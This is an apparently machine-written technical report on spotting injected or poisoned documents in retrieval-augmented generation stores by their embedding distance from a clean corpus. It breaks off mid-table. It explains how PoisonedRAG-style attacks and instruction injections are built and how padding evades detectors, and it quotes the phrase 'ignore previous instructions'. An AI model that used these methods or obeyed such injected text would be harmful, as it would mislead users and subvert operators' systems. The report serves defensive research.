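# Detecting injected documents by their embedding distance from a clean corpus

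## Retrieval, embeddings and injected documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents from a store for each query, and a language model uses them to answer. The model can then use material that was missing from its training data, but anyone who gets a document into the store gains some influence over the answers. One defence compares each new document with a clean corpus, a set of documents that the operator already trusts. An encoder turns every text into a vector, and software measures the distance from the new vector to its nearest neighbours in the clean corpus (the nearest-neighbour score) and flags the document if this distance is unusually large. This is outlier detection applied to text, and OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* lists anomaly detection among the common uses of such vectors. How well the defence works depends on where the adversary's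 texts lie relative to the trusted ones, which varies between attacks.

### One query through a RAG system

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split the articles in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words, known as chunks. A neural network computed a vector for each chunk, and the vectors went into an index built for fast approximate search. For each question, the system fetched the k best-matching chunks, and a second network wrote an answer from the question and the chunks. Lewis and colleagues set k to 5 or 10 during training and used development data to choose its value for the tests.

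Commercial services work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes one that splits each uploaded file into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between consecutive chunks. When a user asks "When did we go to the moon?", the service computes a vector for the question, compares it with the chunk vectors and returns the most similar chunks, 10 at most by default. In the guide's example, a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 has a similarity of 65% to the question, although the two share no words. A sentence about Neil Armstrong reaches 43%, and one about eating a moon cake 28%. The application adds the top k chunks to the model's prompt along with the question, and the model writes its answer. Deployed systems often add steps. For example, OpenAI's file-search tool also rewrites the query, runs a keyword search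 alongside the vector search and reranks the results.

Each chunk of a file has its own vector, and a long file has many chunks. Research papers tend to call a chunk a "document", "passage" or "text", and "document" means a chunk below.

Outsiders can add text wherever the store draws on sources the operator does not control. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) lists forums, collaborative documents, scraped web pages, and systems in which several customers contribute to one store. An insider can do the same to a company's private files. The adversary changes only the stored text, not the model, the operator's instructions or the user's question. The planted text enters the prompt with the other retrieved passages, and Ramakrishnan and Balaji point out that the step that assembles the prompt treats all retrieved text alike.

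### Embeddings and cosine distance

A text's embedding is the vector that an encoder assigns to it. Encoders learn from examples to place texts of similar meaning close together. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) stresses that what counts as similar depends on the training. An encoder trained to match questions with answers and one trained to find paraphrases can place different texts close together. One of OpenAI's encoders produces 1,536 numbers per text by default, and a larger one produces 3,072.

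Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Take three texts with the raw vectors (4, 3), (3, 4) and (−3, 4). Each has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit vectors

a = (0.8, 0.6), b = (0.6, 0.8), c = (−0.6, 0.8).

Scaling a vector to length 1 keeps only its direction. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For unit vectors it equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. This is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for a and b, and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for a and c. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, so a is 0.04 from b and 1 from c. The distance ranges from 0 for vectors in the same direction to 2 for vectors in opposite directions. For unit vectors, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance (0.08 between a and b), so both measures rank neighbours identically, as OpenAI tells developers.

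*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains that trained encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a large positive cosine, whose size varies by encoder. If embeddings spread evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would have a cosine near 0, and hence a distance near 1. A distance of 0.3 may therefore be ordinary for one encoder and extreme for another, so a detector has to judge it against the distances of clean documents under the same encoder.

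Retrieval uses embeddings to compare a document with a question, whereas a distance check uses them to compare a document with other documents. Some retrieval systems use separate encoders for questions and documents.

### Four kinds of injected text

An injected document is any document that an adversary places in the store, whatever it contains. Four kinds matter here because they differ in their text and, mostly, in their embeddings.

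The crudest injected documents are off-topic, such as advertising copy in a store of medical abstracts. An attacker can flood the store with irrelevant passages so that relevant ones drop out of the results, as *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) describes.

Instruction injection is text meant to give the model orders, such as to disregard its earlier instructions and reveal them to the user. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this form indirect because the order arrives in a retrieved document, while the user's query is harmless. The injection can cause the model to leak its system prompt or, if it has access to tools, to use them without authorisation. Some injections are blunt commands, while others, in the harder tiers of Ramakrishnan and Balaji's test set, are disguised as quotations or hypothetical scenarios inside otherwise normal prose.

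Other injected documents contain fluent false statements on the corpus's own topics, with no orders or odd wording. Kumar and colleagues generated three kinds for their experiments by having a language model rewrite genuine passages to add an invented claim, reverse a key fact, or insert a misleading step of reasoning. A poisoned document, in the narrow sense, is a document of this sort planted to make the system give a false or slanted answer.

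The last kind is text that a program has optimised to rank high in retrieval. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes a 2023 method by Zhong and colleagues that alters a passage token by token to raise its similarity to a set of training queries. The output can be gibberish. The method needs access to the retriever's parameters, which an adversary has when the operator uses a publicly available encoder.

### PoisonedRAG, the standard case

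Most later work on false-answer poisoning builds on or tests against *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attack assumes an adversary who picks a question and a false answer and can plant a few texts in the document store, but cannot read the store or query the model. In the paper's running example, the question is who leads OpenAI and the false answer is "Tim Cook". Zou, Geng and colleagues reasoned that a planted text must be similar enough to the question to reach the top k, and must then lead the model to the false answer. In the basic version, each text was the target question followed by a false passage of about 30 words.

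On Natural Questions, a benchmark whose store held 2,681,468 clean texts from Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five passages per question and used Google's PaLM 2 to answer. The false answer appeared for 97% of 100 target questions. The same experiment with other planted texts shows the two conditions coming apart:

| Planted text, five per question | Share of planted texts that reached the top five | Attack success rate |
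|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Machine-optimised strings without meaning | 99% | 1% |
| Instruction injection | 73% | 62% |
| False passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Question followed by false passage | 96% | 97% |

Meaningless strings get retrieved but have almost no effect on the answer. A false passage without the question in front of it reaches the top five only about half the time, yet the attack succeeds for more than two thirds of the questions, so an adversary does not need to fill every slot. An adversary can also combine the two. When Zou and colleagues replaced the leading question with a machine-optimised string, every planted text reached the top five and the success rate stayed at 97%.

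The headline figure comes from a test with five planted texts and five slots, so in most cases the model was given only poisoned texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that attacks of this type work only when poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer, which is easier to achieve in a benchmark than in a store with many good sources on the point. The questions all had short factual answers, and the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rate for current models may well differ.

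The opening question also makes the planted text easy to spot for any filter that compares passages with the query. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted it from Zou and colleagues' texts and found that 93% were still retrieved for their target question, compared with 48% in the table. The rate was probably higher because the setting was easier. Kumar and Sahaym's store held 24,295 documents, about a hundredth as many as Zou and colleagues' store, and their system retrieved ten passages instead of five. An adversary may therefore not need the opening question in a small, specialised store.

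### Where a detector can sit

A detector can check a document when it enters the store or after a query retrieves it. At entry, the detector can use the text, whatever the operator knows about the source, and the whole clean corpus for comparison. It has no query, so it cannot determine which question the document is meant to answer or what the model would do with it. But it runs only once per document, so slow checks are practical, and any document it blocks never reaches a prompt. If the source is a web page that later changes, the new version needs another check.

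After retrieval, the detector also has the question, each passage's similarity to it, and the rest of the top k. Five near-copies of one claim are easier to notice among ten passages than among millions, and some filters look for such clusters. A detector can also test how a passage affects the answer. Kumar and colleagues propose a filter that has the model answer the question once with all k passages and once more with each passage left out, then discards the passage whose removal changes the answer most or raises the model's confidence. With five passages, this takes six model runs per query.

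Delay is the general difficulty with defences that run at query time, because the user is waiting. Kumar and Sahaym timed published defences on one desktop processor. Mean times per query ranged from under half a millisecond for checks on embeddings to 7.3 seconds for a filter that searches the retrieved passages for contradictions. The nearest-neighbour score needs only a document and a clean corpus, so it can run before or after the query arrives.

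Research on defences has concentrated on the stages after the document store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 papers mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the adversary plants content before retrieval. Only 4 of the defence papers deal with the store itself, and 2 of those trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible.

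### Measuring a detector

Suppose an evaluator mixes 50 injected documents with 1,000 clean ones and runs a detector that flags every document scoring above a threshold. The counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of injected documents that the detector flags, 40 of 50 or 80%. Some papers report its complement, the miss rate, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that it flags, 20 of 1,000 or 2%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates and lowering it raises both, so either figure alone says little. (In Ramakrishnan and Balaji's paper the abbreviation TPR stands for task performance retention, a different quantity.)

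AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen injected document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. If three injected documents score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two clean ones score 0.4 and 0.2, the injected document scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

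A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most poisoned documents when deployed. Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical texts with shuffled words to match the length of clean documents, then ran their own detector on them. The AUROC was still 0.953. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false positives, the detector missed 32% of the poisoned texts. At the threshold in use, it missed 98.6%, because that threshold had been set earlier and the padding pushed the scores below it. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, 12 gave no false positive rate at the threshold in use.

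Attack success rate measures the whole system, as the share of attempts in which the adversary gets the intended result. Zou and colleagues counted a success when the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's output. When they checked the outputs by hand, the rate rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2 and fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4. Ramakrishnan and Balaji counted test cases in which the model showed the behaviour the injection was meant to cause. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking studies by their headline rates because definitions, budgets and targets vary so much.

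A detector's true positive rate also doesn't directly determine how often attacks succeed. Missing a meaningless string does little harm, since such strings succeeded 1% of the time in Zou and colleagues' test. And if poisoned texts do need to outnumber correct ones, a detector that flags three of the five texts planted for a question may still prevent the false answer, even though its true positive rate for that question is only 60%.

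## How the nearest-neighbour score works and what it has caught

The nearest-neighbour score requires an encoder, a clean corpus and vector search software. It needs no examples of attacks and no training of its own. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for images, and the same procedure works for documents if a text encoder replaces the image encoder.

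### The algorithm

The operator prepares the clean corpus once:

1. Run the encoder on every clean document to get one vector per document.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Load the vectors into an index that can return the nearest ones to any given vector.

Each new document then goes through three more steps:

4. Run the same encoder on the document and scale the result to length 1.
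5. Search the index for the k nearest clean vectors.
6. Return a distance computed from those k neighbours as the score.

The detector flags the document if the score, usually after some rescaling, exceeds the threshold. Both encoding steps have to use the same encoder, because each encoder has its own coordinates and distances between vectors from different encoders are meaningless. Cutting new documents into chunks of the same size as the clean ones is also sensible, since otherwise the score may partly reflect length.

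An exact search compares the candidate with every clean vector. For a store the size of Kumar and Sahaym's, with 24,295 documents, and an encoder that outputs 1,536 numbers, this takes about 37 million multiplications, which is little work for a desktop processor. For the 2.7 million Wikipedia texts in Zou and colleagues' test, it takes about 4.1 billion, and an approximate index becomes worth considering. Approximate search sometimes misses a true neighbour and returns one further away, which makes the score too high. Unless the index also compresses the vectors, these errors can cause false alarms but can't hide an outlier. In Sun and colleagues' largest experiment, searching more than a million reference images added about 3 milliseconds to the 7 that the neural network took per image. Adding a document to the clean corpus means adding one vector to the index, with no retraining.

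For the last step there are three common choices. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the unit vectors of the clean corpus and z the unit vector of the candidate. The cosine distance to each clean vector is dᵢ = 1 − z·zᵢ. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and write d₍₁₎ for the smallest, d₍₂₎ for the next, and so on. The score can then be

- the nearest distance, d₍₁₎
- the k-th nearest distance, d₍ₖ₎
- the mean of the k nearest, (d₍₁₎ + … + d₍ₖ₎) / k.

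Search software often returns straight-line (Euclidean) distances instead of cosine distances. As mentioned earlier, the square of this distance is twice the cosine distance for unit vectors. Multiplying out shows why:

‖z − zᵢ‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖zᵢ‖² − 2 z·zᵢ = 1 + 1 − 2 z·zᵢ = 2dᵢ.

A threshold of 0.3 in cosine distance thus corresponds to 0.6 in squared straight-line distance, or about 0.77 without the square. Cosine and straight-line distance rank candidates in the same order, except that they can rank them differently when the score is the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours. Suppose one candidate has cosine distances of 0.02 and 0.18 to its two nearest neighbours, and another has 0.09 to both. The first has the higher mean cosine distance (0.10 against 0.09), but the second has the higher mean straight-line distance (0.42 against 0.40). An operator who uses the mean should therefore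 use the same measure throughout.

### An example with five clean vectors

Suppose a clean corpus has five documents, each embedded as a two-dimensional unit vector. Four of them, c₁ to c₄, are spread along an arc and represent the corpus's main subject. The fifth, c₅, is an outlier, such as a canteen menu filed among medical abstracts. The two candidate documents are p = (0.8, 0.6) and q = (−0.6, 0.8).

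| Clean vector | Cosine distance from p | Cosine distance from q |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ = (1, 0) | 0.200 | 1.600 |
| c₂ = (0.96, 0.28) | 0.064 | 1.352 |
| c₃ = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.040 | 0.720 |
| c₄ = (0.28, 0.96) | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| c₅ = (−0.8, 0.6) | 1.280 | 0.040 |

The possible scores are:

| Score | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Second nearest | 0.064 | 0.400 |
| Third nearest | 0.200 | 0.720 |
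| Mean of the three nearest | 0.101 | 0.387 |
| Fifth nearest | 1.280 | 1.600 |

Candidate p lies among the medical abstracts and q lies next to the menu, but each is the same distance from its nearest clean document. With k = 2, q's score is more than six times p's. With k = 5, the scores are closer again, because only four clean documents are on p's subject and its fifth neighbour is the menu.

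### Choosing k

With k = 1, a single stray text in the clean corpus makes everything like it look normal. A larger k removes this weakness but also raises the score of genuine documents on subjects the corpus barely covers. If a hospital's store holds three texts on a rare disease, setting k = 5 compares a genuine fourth text with at least two documents on other subjects.

The score works as an estimate of how densely clean documents fill the space around the candidate. On the surface of a unit sphere in m dimensions, a small patch of radius r has an area of roughly c·r^(m−1), where c is a constant. If k of the n clean vectors lie within distance r of the candidate, the density there is about

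k / (n · c · r^(m−1)).

For fixed k and n, a large distance to the k-th neighbour therefore means a low density. The formula also shows that k should grow with the corpus, because r stays about the same if n and k both double. In practice, Sun and colleagues found that the best k was 1,000 for the full ImageNet training set, which has about 1,000 images in each of 1,000 classes, and 10 for a random 1% of those images. Detection with the 1% sample was almost as good as with the full set.

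One image study tested ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for a collection of 50,000 images in ten classes, but 200 for a collection of the same size in a hundred classes. There is therefore no fixed ratio of k to corpus size. Values this high suit image collections with hundreds of examples per class. A document store may have only a handful of texts on a subject, and tests on text have used much smaller values, such as 3.

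In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the k-th distance and the mean of the k nearest distances performed about equally well when each used its own best k. They preferred the k-th distance because they could prove that, under one assumption, a threshold on it gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier based on the estimated density. The assumption is that outliers are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense region of normal data. This is reasonable for accidental outliers, but an adversary chooses where to put a text, and the proof doesn't cover one who aims for the dense region.

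### From database records to image embeddings

The k-th-neighbour score is older than text embeddings. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, credit it to work by Ramaswamy and colleagues published in 2000, when database researchers were looking for odd records in large tables. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that anomalies lie in sparser regions than normal data. In the same year, Breunig and colleagues presented the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The same distance can then count as normal for a document in a sparse subject but suspicious for one next to a tightly packed subject.

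*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the usual objection to such methods, that distances discriminate poorly when vectors have many dimensions, and embeddings have hundreds or thousands. Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that the methods can still work, but the outcome depends heavily on how the encoder was trained and on scaling.

Sun and colleagues' largest test used a network trained on ImageNet that represents each image as 2,048 numbers. The outliers came from four other collections whose categories don't occur in ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, a false positive rate of 5% in this report's terms, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 38.5% of the outliers on average. On the same embeddings, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the shape of each class's cloud of vectors, missed 63.2%. This gap is the paper's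 main result. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.801 for the Mahalanobis detector.

The average covers a wide range, and outliers that resemble the normal data are much harder to catch, even without an adversary. The detector missed 16% of close-up photographs of textures, which look unlike most ImageNet pictures, but 59% of the photographs in a collection of places. In a smaller experiment with ten classes of small photographs as normal data, the miss rate averaged 11% over five outlier collections, but it was 39% when the outliers came from a related collection of similar photographs with other classes.

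These figures come from a network trained by contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. When the network was trained only to classify images, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 54.7% of the ImageNet outliers, and its AUROC of 0.844 was slightly below the 0.862 of a simpler method that uses the classifier's outputs. Scaling the vectors to length 1 mattered even more. Without it, the miss rate in the contrastive setting rose by 61 percentage points. Normal images tended to have longer vectors than outliers, so two normal images could be far apart in straight-line distance, and the score no longer separated normal images from outliers.

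### How it ranks on text

The closest equivalent for text is a benchmark that treats some classes in a labelled collection as normal and the others as anomalies. Xiao and Fan built twelve such tasks from eight collections. In each, the detectors received only normal texts for reference, as in the defence described here, and then scored a mixture of normal and anomalous texts. Xiao and Fan combined ten general-purpose detectors with 33 embeddings from two older language models, several versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and three OpenAI encoders. Their nearest-neighbour score was the distance to the third-nearest neighbour.

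With the best embedding for each task, this score had the highest average AUROC of all detectors, 0.907. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, scored 0.897; an autoencoder, a neural network that flags whatever it reconstructs badly, scored 0.895; and a kernel density estimate scored 0.893. But picking the best embedding requires labelled anomalies, which an operator guarding against unknown attacks doesn't have. Averaged over all 33 embeddings, the nearest-neighbour score came third with 0.777, behind the autoencoder (0.789) and the local outlier factor (0.783). It is about as good as any alternative and simpler than most, but an operator who picks an encoder without labelled anomalies can expect an AUROC closer to 0.78 than to 0.91.

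The type of anomaly makes a much bigger difference than the detector:

| Normal texts | Anomalies | AUROC, mean over embeddings | AUROC, best embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia entries of one category (five tasks) | Entries of four other categories | 0.84 to 0.95 | 0.975 to 0.999 |
| Reuters reports on earnings and acquisitions | Reports on other subjects | 0.853 | 0.966 |
| Emails from two busy Enron accounts | Emails from accounts with one message | 0.789 | 0.928 |
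| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.746 | 0.946 |
| Positive sentences from film reviews | Negative ones | 0.689 | 0.801 |
| Posts to 19 newsgroups | Posts to a for-sale group | 0.594 | 0.746 |
| Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 0.568 | 0.734 |
| Abstracts in psychology | Abstracts in six other fields | 0.561 | 0.809 |

The score is excellent when the normal texts share a narrow subject and the anomalies have a different one. It does worse with the newsgroups, probably because 19 groups cover so many subjects that an advertisement for a computer or a car is close to some of them. Large document stores are often just as broad. With a typical embedding, the score is barely better than chance at separating positive film reviews from negative ones, which share a subject and most of their vocabulary. It may therefore also miss poisoned documents that copy a genuine passage and reverse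 one fact.

Xiao and Fan also had two small language models read 100 normal texts and then rate other texts directly. On a reduced version of the benchmark, Mistral 7B averaged an AUROC of 0.559 this way, while the nearest-neighbour score on Mistral embeddings averaged 0.792. The language model did better only on film reviews, scoring 0.731 against 0.547 for the distance on full reviews and 0.821 against 0.537 on single sentences. Because the models are small and dated, the averages are weak evidence about which approach is better today. The film-review result is more informative, because a model that reads the text can detect a change of verdict even when the embedding hardly changes.

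Cao and colleagues tested a harder setup with no clean corpus. They mixed roughly 3 to 5% anomalies into each of six collections and ran the detectors on the mixture. According to their summary, the nearest-neighbour score combined with an OpenAI encoder gave the best result on four of the six. It scored 0.954 on false news about COVID, 0.792 on false political statements, 0.642 on hate speech and 0.559 on offensive tweets. They think the COVID items stood out by their style and wording, whereas judging the political statements takes outside knowledge that an embedding lacks. If so, the high COVID score shows that an embedding can capture how false news tends to be written, but a poisoned document written in the style of the corpus would not stand out in this way.

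The nearest-neighbour score did far worse than chance on text-message spam, with an AUROC between 0.17 and 0.32 for the three OpenAI encoders. Cao and colleagues observed that spam messages form compact clusters. When the reference data include the anomalies, a spam message has other spam messages nearby and gets a low score, while ordinary messages, which are more varied, get higher ones. A clean corpus removes the spam neighbours, and in Xiao and Fan's test on the same collection the average AUROC was 0.746. But with two older text representations, Xiao and Fan still got values of about 0.35 or below. Repetitive anomalies may lie in a region that the clean texts surround, and an operator can find this out only by testing the encoder in use.

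Neither benchmark includes anomalies written to escape detection, so the results show only how well distance separates one ordinary kind of text from another. Two recent tests did use injected documents, with scores related to the nearest-neighbour score.

### Adding a set of known attacks

Ramakrishnan and Balaji extended the score with a second reference set. Their filter keeps a set R of embeddings of benign retrieved texts and a smaller set A of embeddings of known attacks. For a passage p with embedding eₚ, the score is

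score(p) = α · d_min(eₚ, R) − β · d_min(eₚ, A),

where d_min is the cosine distance to the nearest member of the set, and α and β are weights. A passage scores high if it is far from all benign texts and close to some known attack. Setting β to zero gives back the ordinary nearest-neighbour score. If the weights are equal and the threshold is zero, the filter flags a passage exactly when its nearest attack is closer than its nearest benign text.

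Invented distances show what the second term does when α and β are both 1:

| Passage | Distance to R | Distance to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passage | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| Reworded known attack | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Attack of an unfamiliar type | 0.35 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Order hidden in on-topic prose | 0.12 | 0.50 | −0.38 |

The reworded attack and the unfamiliar one are equally far from the benign texts, so they get the same ordinary score. Their two-set scores differ by 0.50, and a threshold of zero lets the unfamiliar attack through. A genuine document on a new subject could have the same two distances as that attack, so it would pass too. The two-set score therefore produces fewer false alarms on new subjects than the ordinary score, but it also catches fewer new attacks. The instruction hidden in on-topic prose is still hard to catch with either score.

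Ramakrishnan and Balaji tested the filter on 847 instruction injections, which they made from 200 templates by varying the wording and disguise. The filter alone reduced the share of attacks that produced the intended behaviour from 73.2% to 41.0%, averaged over seven language models. It wrongly flagged 8.2% of a separate set of 500 benign texts, mostly genuine passages that read like instructions, such as technical documentation about system commands. It added about 23 milliseconds per retrieval, 15 of them for computing the embedding.

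The effect varied by type of attack:

| Type of attack | Success without defence | Success with filter alone | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential data | 79.6% | 36.9% | 54% |
| Direct commands | 84.7% | 41.2% | 51% |
| Subtle reframing of the model's role | 68.4% | 38.6% | 44% |
| Replacing the model's objective | 71.0% | 43.7% | 38% |
| Effects that persist over several retrievals | 62.3% | 44.8% | 28% |

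Ramakrishnan and Balaji also report that the filter reduced the success of basic attacks by 78%, but that of advanced attacks, which spread the manipulation over several steps, by only 42%. A distance score should work better on basic attacks, because stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" are unlike most documents and like each other. The size of the gap is harder to reconcile with the other figures. The overall success rate fell from 73.2% to 41.0%, a reduction of 44%, which is barely more than the reduction for advanced attacks. Unless the filter did even worse on intermediate attacks than on advanced ones, basic attacks could make up no more than about 6% of the attacks that succeeded without a defence. That share would be surprisingly small, since 177 of the 847 test cases are direct commands.

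The test also can't show how much the embeddings contributed, because the filter also looked for keywords such as "ignore", "override" and "system prompt", and Ramakrishnan and Balaji give results only for the combination. Keyword matching alone might account for much of the success against basic attacks. They don't specify the score's weights or threshold, so another team couldn't reproduce it exactly. The seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, were about two years old when the paper appeared in November 2025. Newer models may follow injected instructions more or less often, which would change both success rates. The filter's false positive rate would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on the model that writes the answers.

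### Screening a store without a clean corpus

Källman and Sjödahl (2026) tried anomaly detection on real documents from the Swedish public sector in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*. The documents belong to an AI Sweden project that is developing SVEA, an assistant for public employees. Källman and Sjödahl separately screened collections from the Swedish government (16,828 chunks from 86 sources) and the country's media authority (5,537 chunks from 692 sources).

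They planted both prompt injections and hate speech. The prompt injections came from an existing dataset, with 300 for the government collection and 92 for the media authority's. A language model with its refusals removed produced the hate speech by rewriting genuine chunks, giving 288 and 83 texts respectively. A multilingual encoder embedded everything, and a program called UMAP reduced the vectors to fewer dimensions while trying to preserve which points are neighbours.

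Källman and Sjödahl then ran two anomaly detectors on each collection. HDBSCAN groups points into dense clusters and flags those that belong to none, and the researchers added a check for outliers at the edges of clusters. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after few splits. Neither detector compares a chunk with a trusted set, so neither is a nearest-neighbour score as this report uses the term, although HDBSCAN also relies on distances between neighbours. For comparison, Källman and Sjödahl machine-translated every chunk into English and classified the text with models trained to recognise prompt injections or toxic language.

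| Planted text and collection | HDBSCAN: true / false positive rate | Isolation Forest: true / false positive rate | Text classifier: true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections, government | 39.0% / 36.8% | 22.7% / 21.4% | 64.0% / 1.0% |
| Prompt injections, media authority | 62.0% / 57.6% | 8.7% / 8.7% | 79.4% / 10.1% |
| Hate speech, government | 49.6% / 24.6% | 10.1% / 11.1% | 57.3% / 1.0% |
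| Hate speech, media authority | 24.1% / 36.9% | 3.6% / 5.3% | 65.1% / 10.2% |

Isolation Forest flagged planted texts about as often as clean ones, so it did no better than picking chunks at random. HDBSCAN was clearly better than chance only for hate speech in the government collection. In the same collection it found 117 of the 300 prompt injections, but also flagged about 6,200 clean chunks that someone would have to check. Even these results depend on settings that Källman and Sjödahl chose knowing which chunks were planted, which an operator facing a real attack would not know.

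One likely reason is that hundreds of similar texts can form a cluster of their own, which a detector that looks for isolated points then treats as normal. The nearest-neighbour score failed on spam for the same reason. Källman and Sjödahl tested a remedy in which the classifier checks a few chunks from every cluster, then the whole cluster if it finds something. In the media authority's collection, this caught 44.2% of the planted hate speech, compared with 1.3% when the classifier checked only HDBSCAN's outliers, but the false positive rate rose from 2.7% to 14.2%. Much of the hate speech had apparently been inside clusters. For prompt injections, the sampling didn't raise the detection rate in either collection, so clustering can't be the whole explanation. The compression step may have contributed, because it preserves neighbourhoods better than the distances that an outlier score needs.

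Källman and Sjödahl recommend using the anomaly detectors to preselect chunks for the classifiers, mainly to save time. For hate speech in the government collection, HDBSCAN followed by the classifier took 270 seconds instead of 2,196 and reduced the false positive rate from 1.0% to 0.2%, but the true positive rate fell from 57.3% to 35.1%. Speed matters less when chunks arrive a few at a time and each needs only one check on entry. Running the classifier on everything would then catch more with little added time, provided a classifier exists for the attack and the language.

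## Putting scores on a common range and choosing a threshold

Before choosing a threshold, an operator has to calibrate the nearest-neighbour scores by comparing them with the scores of clean documents from the same corpus, computed with the same encoder.

### What a distance of 0.3 means

How much of the range from 0 to 2 real distances fill depends on the encoder. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 19 encoders on seven collections of short texts. The average cosine between randomly paired texts indicates how far apart an encoder places unrelated texts:

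| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Mean distance of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| BGE-large | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| E5-large | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

A distance of 0.3 means that the corpus contains something clearly related when the embedding model is all-mpnet-base, but with E5-large it is the distance between two random texts. Even an unrelated document usually scores somewhat below the random-pair distance, because its nearest neighbour is closer than a random text, so a threshold of 0.35 would hardly ever flag anything with E5-large. GPT-2 generates text and was not trained as an embedder, and nearly all its vectors point the same way.

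*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* compares distances from six encoders with human ratings of sentence similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. With three of the encoders, pairs at a distance of about 0.2 had average human ratings between 0.70 and 0.76. With e5-base and gte-base, pairs at the same distance averaged only about 0.2. The share of test pairs within that distance ranged from 17.5% with all-mpnet-base to 84.5% with gte-base. The encoders differed mainly in scale. All six ordered the pairs about equally well, and their rank correlations with the human ratings were between 0.81 and 0.86.

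Training explains part of the difference in scale. E5 was trained with a very low "temperature" of 0.01, which makes small differences in cosine count as large ones during training, so the encoder can do well without spreading its vectors out much. Neither study includes encoders available only as an online service. An operator who uses one can embed a few hundred clean documents and measure the distances between random pairs.

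Scores also depend on the size of the corpus, because neighbours get closer as it grows. The density formula in the previous section gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose clean documents vary in about ten independent directions, and the corpus grows tenfold without covering new subjects. The straight-line distance to the nearest neighbour then shrinks by a factor of 10^(1/10), or 1.26, and the cosine distance by the square of that, 1.58. A typical score of 0.30 falls to 0.19. A threshold set when the corpus was small may therefore be too lenient once it has grown.

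### Scoring the clean documents

Calibration has to score every clean document as if it were new. If the document is already in the index, a search for its nearest neighbours returns the document itself at distance 0, which makes its score too low. With k = 1, every clean score is 0, and any new text that isn't an exact copy scores higher than the whole clean corpus. With k = 3, the document takes up one of the three places, so its score is the distance to its second-nearest neighbour instead of its third. A threshold based on these scores flags too many genuine documents.

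The remedy is to leave each document out when scoring it, for example by requesting k + 1 neighbours and discarding the document itself. This isn't enough if the operator cuts files into overlapping chunks. With an overlap of half a chunk, as in OpenAI's retrieval service, a chunk's nearest neighbour is probably the next chunk of the same file. A chunk from a new file has no neighbours from its own file in the clean corpus. A fair comparison therefore leaves out the entire file and any other versions of it.

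Alternatively, the operator can set some clean documents aside and score them against the rest. This is the usual procedure in statistics, but the documents set aside no longer serve as neighbours, which can noticeably raise scores on subjects with only a few texts.

### Five ways to rescale a score

Suppose a candidate document has a raw distance of d = 0.35. The operator has scored 999 clean documents, and their scores have a mean of 0.20, a standard deviation of 0.05, a minimum of 0.08 and a maximum of 0.40. Twelve of them are at or above 0.35. The table gives the candidate's result under five common methods. The last column repeats the calculation with the highest clean score changed from 0.40 to 0.90, perhaps because the clean corpus contains an off-topic document.

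| Method | Formula | Result | Result with one clean score of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
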